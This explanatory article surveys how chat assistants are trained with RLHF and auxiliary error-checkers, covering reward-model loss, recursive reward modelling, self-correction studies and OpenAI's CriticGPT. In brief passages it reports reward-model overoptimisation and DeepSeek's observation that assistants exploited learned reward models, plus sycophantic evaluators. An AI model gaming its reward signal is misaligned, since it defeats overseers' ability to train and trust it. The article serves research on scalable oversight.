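# Training chat assistants with an auxiliary model that checks their errors

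## How a reward model trains a chat assistant and where an error-checker fits

A chat assistant is a language model trained to answer questions and carry out instructions. The model first learns to predict the next word across a large body of text, but this skill alone does not make it useful to someone who wants an answer. Developers therefore add further stages of training. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and a separate reward model learns from their comparisons to score any answer. Developers then train the assistant to produce answers that score well.

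Assistants trained this way still invent facts, write faulty code and make calculation errors. One proposal is to reduce these mistakes with a checker, an auxiliary model that examines the assistant's answers for errors. Some checkers, known as critics, explain in writing what is wrong with an answer. Others, known as verifiers, give a verdict or a score. Developers have to fit either kind into a training process built around preferences rather than errors.

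### The InstructGPT recipe

The standard reference for RLHF in chat assistants is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned GPT-3, a general-purpose text model, into a family of assistants named InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

1. Contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
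2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst, for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on every pair within each ranking, so a ranking of nine answers yielded up to 36 comparisons.
3. The fine-tuned model from the first step answered about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Contractors supplied no labels at this stage.

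The reward model is itself a language model, with its word-predicting layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Its training minimises a loss, which for one pair of answers is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ the answer the grader preferred, y₂ the answer the grader rejected, and r the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives the formula from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons in which every item has a hidden strength and the stronger item usually wins. The loss is small when the reward model gives a high probability to the grader's choice. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both leaves it unchanged.

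In the third step the quantity to maximise is, on average over prompts and answers,

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the assistant in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model from step one. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without it, the assistant could wander towards strange answers that the reward model scores highly although people would not, a problem known as overoptimisation. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. At that setting, an answer that has become 100 times more likely than it was at the start loses about 0.09 points, so the penalty is a mild one. Their final models also mixed in some ordinary text prediction, to limit the loss of skill on standard language tests.

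Contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. Plain RLHF can therefore reduce some errors without a checker, although the remaining error rate leaves much room for improvement.

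InstructGPT still made mistakes. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories instead of rejecting the premise. It also hedged on simple questions that had a clear answer. They suspected that the hedging came partly from their own instructions. They had asked contractors to reward epistemic humility, so the contractors may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference.

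### When the grader misses an error

For example, suppose a reward model scores two answers to a programming question. It currently gives 1.2 to answer A, which works, and 0.4 to answer B, which reads more smoothly but contains a bug.

If the grader prefers A, the gap in the formula is 0.8, the reward model's probability for that choice is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the grader overlooks the bug and ranks B first, the gap becomes −0.8, the probability falls to 0.31, and the loss rises to 1.17. Training then reduces the loss by raising the score of B, the flawed answer, and lowering the score of A.

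The mistaken label also has a stronger effect on training than the correct one, because it contradicts a good reward model's prediction. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap has a size of one minus the probability the model assigns to the label. That slope is 0.31 for the correct label and 0.69 for the mistaken one, more than twice as steep.

One such slip does little damage if other graders catch similar bugs. Over many comparisons of the same kind, the loss is lowest when the score gap equals the logarithm of the odds that graders choose one answer over the other. If four graders in ten miss the bug and choose B, the gap settles at log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in favour of A, which is the right direction. If six in ten miss it, the gap settles at 0.41 in favour of B, and collecting more comparisons does not correct the mistake. The third step of the recipe then trains the assistant to write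 more answers like B. The loss depends on which answer graders chose, not on which is correct, so the recipe cannot teach the assistant to avoid errors that graders do not notice.

How often this happens depends on the graders and their working conditions. In the InstructGPT project, most comparisons were labelled by just one contractor to save money, and contractors agreed about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness when labelling the training data, and reversed that priority only for the final evaluations. Contractors were also generally told to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. Skipping avoids bad labels, but it leaves the reward model with little training data on the questions where errors are hardest to spot.

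Later work suggests that other projects have similar problems. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure among the common failures of preference collection, because hurried annotators may rely on superficial features, and says that forced ratings hide real uncertainty. In experiments for *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice that their recorded preferences had been swapped, and reward models learned from the unstable labels without any visible change in the standard metrics. Graders also miss factual errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) report that critic models found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked "flawless".

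### From preferences to errors

The proposed extension adapts the reward-model recipe to error-checking. Developers would collect judgments about errors, fit a model to them, and use that model in training the assistant.

The mathematics needs little change. A verifier can learn from single answers, each carrying a label c that is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Lambert gives the usual loss for this case, which in its simplest form is

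loss = −[ c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p) ]

where p is the verifier's estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. Labels can apply to the final answer, which gives an outcome reward model, or to each step of the reasoning, which gives a process reward model. The choice affects which errors the verifier can learn about. A solution that reaches the right result through a faulty argument counts as fully correct under an outcome label. The reinforcement learning step can stay as it is, since the same algorithms work whether the reward comes from a model of human preferences or from what Lambert calls a verification function, which checks a mathematical result or a piece of code.

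The analogy is looser for the labels. A grader is the main authority on which answer she prefers, but whether an answer contains an error is a matter of fact, and she may be unable to tell. She may not notice, for example, that a program crashes on an empty file. If developers train a checker on the judgments of the same graders who missed the bug in answer B, the checker is likely to miss it too.

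Developers can, however, check facts against evidence other than the grader's opinion by running the code, comparing a result with a known solution or looking up a source. They can also choose a better judge. For mathematics and coding questions, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes language models as more efficient and reliable than human annotators, who may not be experts in every type of problem. The extension is therefore most useful where the label does not depend solely on one person's unaided reading of the answer. For many chat requests, no such evidence is available, and whether an omission or a misleading emphasis counts as an error is partly a matter of judgment.

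### Recursive reward modelling

The idea that models should help people evaluate other models is older than InstructGPT. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) described it and called it recursive reward modelling. It was meant for tasks whose results people cannot easily evaluate because the results are too technical, too complex or too slow to show their effects.

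The procedure starts with an agent A₁ that learns from ordinary human feedback. When developers train the next agent, A₂, A₁ helps the user evaluate A₂'s work. A₂ then helps evaluate A₃, and so on. The helper might summarise a large quantity of data, supply background information or solve a sub-problem for the user. If the agent being trained writes fantasy novels, for example, helpers could summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose, so that the user doesn't have to read each novel in full. For an agent that writes research papers, a helper would review whether the experiments were sound and whether the text reports them accurately. A critic that points out mistakes in a chat assistant's answers is a one-step version of this procedure.

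The scheme assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledged exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer may be as hard as answering the question. They argued that evaluation is easier again if the user also asks for an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than writing one. For the same reason, it is useful for an error-checker to write critiques. Someone told only that an answer is incorrect has to redo the work to know whether to believe it, but if a critique identifies the faulty line, they can check that line.

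Two difficulties carry over directly to checkers. The first is that if the evaluation neglects some aspect of the result, the new agent may change that aspect in any direction. Leike and colleagues suggested that one agent could propose how to divide up the evaluation while another critiqued the proposal for omissions. The second is that errors may accumulate, with small mistakes by the helper causing larger ones in the agent it helps to train. They left open whether this would happen, and hoped that training agents to look for and counteract mistakes might dampen them instead. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI, gives the example of an evaluator prone to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) that helps to train a worse agent at the next level. It also notes that outputs may eventually become too complex for people to evaluate even with assistance.

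### Where a checker can enter training

There are five main places in the recipe where a checker, or a reward for checking, can go:

- A checker can help human graders by pointing out possible errors before they judge the answers.
- A checker can score answers during reinforcement learning, either in place of the usual reward model or alongside it.
- A critic can supply critiques that guide the revision of flawed answers, and developers can then train the assistant on the revised versions.
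- Developers can let the assistant try again and reward it for a second attempt that corrects the first.
- Developers can reward the assistant for reporting its own errors accurately, whatever the quality of the answer itself.

Ouyang and colleagues had already suggested a human version of this idea, in which contractors could edit answers or write critiques of them instead of only comparing them. In work on critics, such as *DeepCritic* (2025), a model writes the critique, which helps the model that wrote the answer refine it.

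Where the checker enters training determines whether a person can catch its mistakes. A human grader who receives a false alarm, a report of an error that does not exist, can read the answer and dismiss the report. If the checker's score goes straight into the reward, no person reviews it, and a false alarm teaches the assistant to avoid something correct. Missed errors are harder to catch in either case because there is no report to question.

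### Two meanings of "critic"

PPO uses a "critic" in an older sense of the word from reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model that acts is the actor and a value network, which estimates future reward, is the critic. For a chat assistant, this network predicts how much reward the assistant will receive. PPO compares the prediction with the actual reward, and the difference, called the advantage, determines whether the answer becomes more or less likely.

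The prediction is necessary because, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out, there is no way to know whether a reward of 10 is good or bad without a baseline. Suppose an answer scores 1.2. If the value function predicted 0.9, the advantage is 0.3 and training makes the answer more likely. If it predicted 1.5, the advantage is −0.3 and training makes the answer less likely. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the value function estimates the probability that the assistant will answer the prompt correctly, as *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) explains. This estimate does not identify what is wrong with a particular answer. The critics that McAleese and colleagues trained, by contrast, take in a question and a finished answer and write a description of specific errors.

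The two kinds of critic are independent. PPO training for language models typically keeps four models in memory. *Learning Without Critics* (2025) lists them as the assistant, the value function, a frozen copy of the assistant for the drift penalty, and the reward model. A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), removes the value function and instead samples several answers to the same prompt, using their average reward as the baseline. Researchers therefore call GRPO "critic-free", but developers can still combine it with a checker that writes critiques.

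*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) combines the two meanings of "critic" by replacing the numerical value estimate with text that says how good an action is and explains why, based on what may happen next. In research on error-checking, though, "critic" normally means the model that writes critiques, so "value function" is the clearer name for the predictor inside PPO.

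## Whether a model can correct its own errors without a trained checker

Before training a checker, developers can ask the assistant to review and revise its own answer. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no outside information about whether the answer was wrong. It requires more computing when the assistant answers, but no error labels or second model. A trained checker is worth building only if it does better than both self-correction and other ways of using the same amount of computing.

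### The arithmetic of revising

A revision can correct a wrong answer, but it can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that amounts to

change in accuracy = (share wrong × rate of fixing) − (share right × rate of spoiling)

The fixing rate is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the spoiling rate is the share of right answers that become wrong.

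Suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and revision fixes 25% of its wrong answers, a gain of 5. If revision also spoils 5% of the right answers, the assistant loses 4 and ends at 81%. If it spoils 10%, the assistant loses 8 and ends at 77%. Revision breaks even when it spoils 6.25% of the right answers. For an assistant that starts at 95%, fixing 25% of the wrong answers gains only 1.25 points, and the break-even rate falls to about 1.3%. The more accurate an assistant already is, the fewer false alarms it can act on before revision lowers its accuracy. The same arithmetic applies when the error reports come from a trained checker.

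In Zhang's measurements, the effect of revision depended heavily on how many answers were right at first. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, initially solved only 230 of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, a low score for this model that left many errors to fix. Revision fixed 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19% of its right ones, raising accuracy by 25.5 points. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B initially answered 2,921 of 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions correctly. Revision again fixed 35% of the wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of the right ones, but accuracy fell by 1.1 points because that meant 159 answers spoiled and 122 fixed.

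### Early tests

In 2023 several published methods appeared to show that language models could correct their own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), common-sense multiple choice (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). They asked each model to answer, review its answer, and answer again using the review, for up to two rounds. They did this once with access to the correct answers and once without. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

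| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds, no correct answers | With correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

The last column explains the earlier positive results. In that version, as in two of the earlier methods, the experimenters stopped the revision as soon as the answer matched the known solution. The model therefore could not change a right answer to a wrong one, and the formula can give only a gain or no change. Even random guessing on a multiple-choice test would improve if every wrong answer earned a second try. This method has little practical use because it requires already having the correct answers.

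Without the correct answers, every model did worse after two rounds of self-correction. Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the review request on Llama-2 and GPT-4-Turbo, and none restored either model to its original score. They attributed GPT-3.5's sharp drop on CommonSenseQA to wrong options that look relevant to the question, which the model may switch to when asked to reconsider. Most of these tests used samples of 100 or 200 questions, so drops of a point or two could be due to chance, but the larger ones are unlikely to be.

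Reviewing and revising also takes more computation, because the model produces several responses to one question. Huang and colleagues studied a related method, multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model criticise each other's answers. A single answer scored 76.7% on GSM8K. Debate with nine responses per question scored 83.0%, but taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%. The comparison does not cover one model revising its own answer, but any method that uses extra responses should be 

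compared with a vote over the same number.

Some apparent gains from self-correction come from a poor first prompt. In one earlier experiment, the model had to write text containing a list of given words, and the review prompt had fuller instructions than the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues reran the experiment, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the first answer scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

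A similar effect may explain some successes outside reasoning. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that small models gave less biased and less toxic answers when prompted to revise them. But when they showed a model two of its own responses and asked which was less toxic, it chose correctly less often than its success at detoxifying would suggest. The prompt apparently improved the answers without the model recognising what had been wrong with them.

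### Finding a mistake and fixing it

To correct itself, a model must notice an error and then fix it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested these two skills separately. The researchers collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for tasks such as sorting words and multi-step arithmetic, with the first mistake marked in each. The tasks needed no expertise, and the human annotators agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were.

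Five models had to name the first faulty step in a solution or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, answering correctly 52.9% of the time. Asking about each step separately, with written reasoning, made models more likely to report mistakes in solutions that had none. Tyen and colleagues suspected this was because each additional check was another chance for a false alarm.

In one test of self-correction, PaLM 2 was told where its first mistake was. The model discarded that step, generated a different one and continued from there. Depending on the task, this fixed between 18% and 44% of wrong answers and made between 0% and 11% of right ones wrong. A solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, so replacing the mistaken step can sometimes make the answer worse. Restarting from a random step fixed far fewer wrong answers.

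Even knowing exactly where an error is does not guarantee that revision will improve accuracy. On a task of tracking shuffled objects, revision corrected 43.9% of wrong answers but made 6.7% of right ones wrong. Tyen and colleagues calculated that these rates would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%. The break-even accuracy is about 87%, but this estimate is rough because the 6.7% rate comes from only 45 initially right answers.

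Newer models still have trouble locating errors, at least in long tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, could find the first mistake in long records of AI agents at work. They found the exact step in 7% to 27% of software engineering runs and 23% to 32% of runs on general computer tasks. Detecting that a run had failed was easier. The best model in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers agents that use tools, judged 81.6% of individual steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of cases. One early mistake can make many later steps wrong, and the later errors are easier to spot than the one that caused them.

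Tyen and colleagues also tested an approach close to adding a trained checker. They trained a small version of PaLM 2 to locate mistakes, holding out each of their five tasks in turn for testing and training on the other four. It beat a prompted, much larger PaLM 2 on four of the five held-out tasks, in one case by 37.7% to 18.0%. But their simulations suggested that a mistake-finder needs to be right about 60–70% of the time before its gains reliably exceed its losses, and the small model was well below that. Training on errors therefore helped with locating mistakes, which is harder than correcting them, but not yet enough to be useful.

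### When revision helps

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed this literature in 2024. They excluded experiments that relied on known answers or on weak first prompts, and found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone on general tasks. They agreed with Tyen and colleagues that the bottleneck is the feedback, since models can usually improve an answer once they have a reliable account of what is wrong with it. They identified three conditions under which self-correction works:

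- The answer is much easier to check than to produce. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately.
- Reliable outside feedback is available, such as the result of running a program.
- Developers have fine-tuned the model on a large set of examples of feedback or revision. Many of the successful projects used more than 100,000 examples.

Recursive reward modelling assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. The first condition limits this assumption, because Kamoi and colleagues found that it holds only for certain tasks when a model judges its own work. The third condition supports training a checker, but also shows that this may take a lot of data.

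Later experiments fit the first condition well. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models and found the largest gains on logic puzzles that require setting variables to true or false so that a formula holds. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but can be checked by substituting the values. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%, and no model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the puzzles.

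On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 35.4% after it revised its answers, which is not a statistically significant change. The published counts imply that the model corrected 16% of its wrong answers and made 27% of its right ones wrong. It avoided a lower score only because about two-thirds of its first answers were wrong. In the word game Codenames, which has no single correct move, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result.

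Zhang ran the broadest test, with 29 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in 82 combinations of model and task. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 combinations on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on grade-school mathematics and 9 of 26 on inferring causes from correlations. Revision often helped, so the claim that models cannot correct their reasoning is too strong as a general rule. But a developer who added revision without measuring its effect would have made the assistant less accurate in nearly half of the combinations.

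One response is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained small classifiers, called gates, to decide whether to ask for a revision based on the first answer and signals such as the model's confidence. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but reached 86.0% with a gate. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on the causal task, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and adding a gate eliminated the entire gain. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the records do not confirm that every gate was tested only on unseen questions. Zhang also did not test commercial frontier systems. A gate learns from labelled examples, so it is itself a simple trained checker that predicts whether a revision will help.

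### Self-correction from final-answer rewards

The main alternative to a trained checker is to train the assistant itself differently. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model that learned from problems with checkable answers. A program compared each mathematical answer with the known solution and ran code against tests. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and the response followed the required format. DeepSeek did not score the reasoning or use a critic. It left out learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen assistants exploit them during large-scale training.

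The model's pass@1 (the share of problems it solved with a single sampled answer) rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its reasoning grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this behaviour. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common in its reasoning.

The training algorithm suggests how this can happen. DeepSeek used GRPO and sampled 16 solutions to each problem. Suppose 4 of the 16 are correct and, ignoring the format reward, earn 1 each. The average reward, which is GRPO's baseline, is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. GRPO divides each solution's distance from the average by the standard deviation, so a correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and an incorrect one −0.58. Training makes all the text of a correct solution more likely, including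 any passage where the model noticed a slip and went back. If the model talks itself out of a right answer, training makes that text less likely. The reward thus takes account of both fixing and spoiling without anyone labelling an error. (Other methods, such as SCoRe, reward a corrected second attempt directly.)

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from correcting mistakes. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They marked each point where a model reached a possible answer and looked at what it did next. More than 90% of the later reflections kept the same answer or moved from one correct form to another, and in most cases under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text and added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points to accuracy.

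Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned two smaller models on solutions containing different amounts of reflection. Training on the most reflective solutions made the models about 4 points more accurate than training on the least reflective ones. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. This suggests that looking back over a finished answer contributes little. Backtracking before the first answer may still help, because they counted slips repaired at that stage as part of the first attempt.

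Other studies of reasoning models have also found that such late corrections are rare. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers by checking them afterwards, and all five corrections were to formatting. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied models that keep producing solutions after completing one. Excluding problems where both the first and later solutions were right, the later ones turned a right answer wrong in 13–21% of cases and a wrong answer right in 1–7%. This is a net harm, whereas Kang and colleagues found a small gain. The two studies divided the reasoning differently and used different models, so their figures are not directly comparable.

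### Inserted errors and a model's own errors

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models can recover from errors they do not mention. They inserted a false calculation, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into a model's reasoning on a grade-school problem and let the model continue. Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs) still gave the right final answer in 55–78% of cases, although their written reasoning remained wrong. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. The pattern held on newly written problems, so the models probably had not just memorised the answers.

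The models were much worse at recovering from their own errors. Without an inserted error, wrong reasoning led to a right answer on at most 1.9% of all questions, the rate for the 8-billion-parameter model. That model's reasoning was wrong on 17.5% of questions, so it recovered in about one case in nine. The difference may arise because a model would not normally make the inserted error, whereas its own errors come from gaps in the same knowledge it uses to check them. Checkers trained from similar models may have the same gaps. Experiments with inserted errors can greatly overstate how well a model or checker will handle natural ones.

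Phan and colleagues also tried to strengthen this ability without further training. They computed the average difference in a model's internal activity between runs where it recovered from an inserted error and ordinary runs, then added this difference to the model's activity while it worked. On problems with inserted errors, Qwen3-4B improved from 77% to nearly 90%, while subtracting the difference lowered its score to just over 50%. The gains on ordinary problems were small. The 32-billion-parameter model rose from 63.3% to 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, or one more problem out of 30.

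Final-answer rewards are therefore a strong alternative to a trained checker in mathematics and programming, even if much of their benefit comes from better first attempts. They help little with requests that have no known solution and no test to run, so a trained checker could add more there. *DeepSeek-R1* uses learned reward models for general requests, including one for helpfulness trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because it found that longer use could lead the assistant to exploit them.

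## Training a critic to help the people who grade answers

Developers still rely on people to compare answers that a program cannot check, and the most direct use of a critic is to help those people. The critic lists possible errors in each answer, and the grader decides which errors are real before choosing the better answer. The rest of the RLHF process stays the same. Developers hope that more accurate labels will lead to a more accurate reward model, and so to an assistant that makes fewer errors.

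OpenAI published the two studies closest to this proposal, one on summaries in 2022 and one on code in 2024. Both tested whether a critic helps people find errors.

### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, worked on summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They trained a single language model on six tasks:

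- write a summary
- judge whether a summary has flaws
- write a critique of a summary
- judge whether a critique is valid and helpful
- revise a summary in response to a critique
- revise a summary without a critique

In one example, the summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique pointed out that the setting was a video game, and the revised summary included that detail.

The model learned all six tasks by imitating human examples, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. A single model was trained on all of them because any mistake it can recognise when writing a summary should also be one it can recognise when critiquing a summary.

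Saunders and colleagues then asked labellers to write as many critiques of a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. With this help, labellers found about 50% more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the summaries written by the model, up from 54%, and gave those summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, down from 5.6. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but some were more serious.

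Labellers edited only 15% of the model's critiques they adopted, so these figures could be misleading if they were accepting whatever the model suggested. To check for this, Saunders and colleagues had some people write summaries in which they deliberately hid a flaw, and then judge the critiques that others wrote. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% of the time without it. The writers of the summaries considered 71% of the assisted critiques valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so the additional critiques were about as reliable as those people wrote alone.

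Labellers in the experiment listed the flaws in one summary, whereas RLHF graders choose between answers. Saunders and colleagues had first tried a comparison task but found it harder to work with. The summaries were also fairly easy to judge, taking people up to about ten minutes each, so the study provides little evidence about tasks that people cannot evaluate well alone.

### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

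A critic can help a grader only with flaws that it can put into words. Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether models detect more flaws than they explain. They compared three abilities by measuring the quality of the answers that each one yields:

- **Generation:** the model writes one answer.
- **Discrimination:** the model writes two answers, and the researchers keep the one it judges less likely to be flawed.
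- **Critique:** the model writes two answers and criticises both. A person judges whether each criticism is valid and how serious it is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious flaw.

For example, suppose a model writes two summaries of a court case, and one names the wrong defendant. If the model gives that summary an 80% chance of being flawed and the other a 30% chance, discrimination selects the right one. Critique leads a person to choose it only if the model also writes that the defendant's name is wrong. If the model writes instead that both summaries are short, the person has no good reason to prefer either.

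On summaries, discrimination yielded better answers than critique, even though critique had the advantage of a person filtering out invalid criticisms. The gap stayed about the same as models became more capable. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not express in critiques. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) refers to problems that models "can't or don't articulate".

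Saunders and colleagues noted another possible explanation for the gap. A discriminator might recognise the writing style of a labeller whose summaries often have flaws, and predict a flaw without having found one that a critique could describe. The gap also varied by task. Discrimination was ahead on logic puzzles, but critique was ahead on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

In their later work on code, McAleese and colleagues trained separate models, called discriminators, to predict whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. Critics caught many bugs that the discriminators missed. In the tenth of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. Asking a model for a yes-or-no verdict therefore does not reveal everything it could point out in a critique.

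### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

The 2022 model learned to write critiques only by imitation. For the 2024 study, McAleese and colleagues trained a critic called CriticGPT with RLHF, using much the same process as for ChatGPT. CriticGPT is a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a question and an answer and comments on quoted parts of the answer.

In one example, a user asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT warned that files in a directory with a similar name could pass this check. For example, the path "/safedir2/passwords" would pass.

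The training had four steps, followed by a search whenever the critic was used:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. One contractor changed a function that makes several separate lists so that it returned the same list several times over. Editing one list would then change them all.
2. The same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code: three from models and the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated whether each critique caught the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, or included false alarms or nitpicks (trivial complaints), and then ranked the critiques overall.
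3. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings. They also included ordinary comparisons from ChatGPT's training.
4. They used PPO to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.
5. When using the critic, they generated 28 critiques of each answer and selected one according to its reward-model score and its number of comments.

To keep the bugs subtle, contractors checked each one against an existing critic. They were supposed to use only bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts, but the researchers did not strictly enforce this.

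### Why contractors inserted bugs

A simpler way to train the critic, asking contractors to choose the best critiques of ordinary ChatGPT answers, would have had the same weakness as asking them to grade the answers. A contractor who cannot spot a bug cannot tell that a critique has missed it, and may be unable to check an obscure claim. Many ordinary answers also contain no serious bug, so critiques of them teach the critic little.

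A contractor who inserts a bug knows that it is there and what it does, so the label doesn't depend on someone noticing the error. Contractors agreed with each other about critiques more often when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without inserted bugs performed much worse in automated tests, on both inserted and natural bugs.

The disadvantage is that inserted bugs differ from the mistakes that models make. Before McAleese and colleagues added the search step, CriticGPT had learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Phan and colleagues found a related problem with reasoning models, which recovered from inserted errors much more often than from their own. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert more realistic bugs, but left this to future work.

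The researchers also tested CriticGPT on natural bugs, taken from answers that an earlier grader had marked down with a clear explanation. These were real ChatGPT mistakes, but a person had already caught them. The test therefore cannot show how well CriticGPT finds the natural errors that graders overlook, which are the main reason for using a critic.

### How well CriticGPT found errors

On code with inserted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of these bugs than the contractors did, even though the contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues attributed the contractors' lower scores mainly to shorter reviews, and also to unfamiliar software libraries and difficult bugs.

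The advantage was smaller on natural bugs. The study's abstract reports that people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives the same figure for a comparison with ChatGPT. Both figures are correct because the two comparisons gave almost identical results.

| Comparison on natural bugs | First preferred |
|---|---|
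| CriticGPT over a contractor | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% |
| Contractor helped by CriticGPT over a contractor alone | 60.4% |

Extrapolating from models of different sizes, McAleese and colleagues also estimated that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times more pretraining compute to match CriticGPT run without its search step. This suggests that training a model specifically for critique takes much less compute than relying on larger models. The estimate is rough and applies to inserted bugs, the type CriticGPT was trained on.

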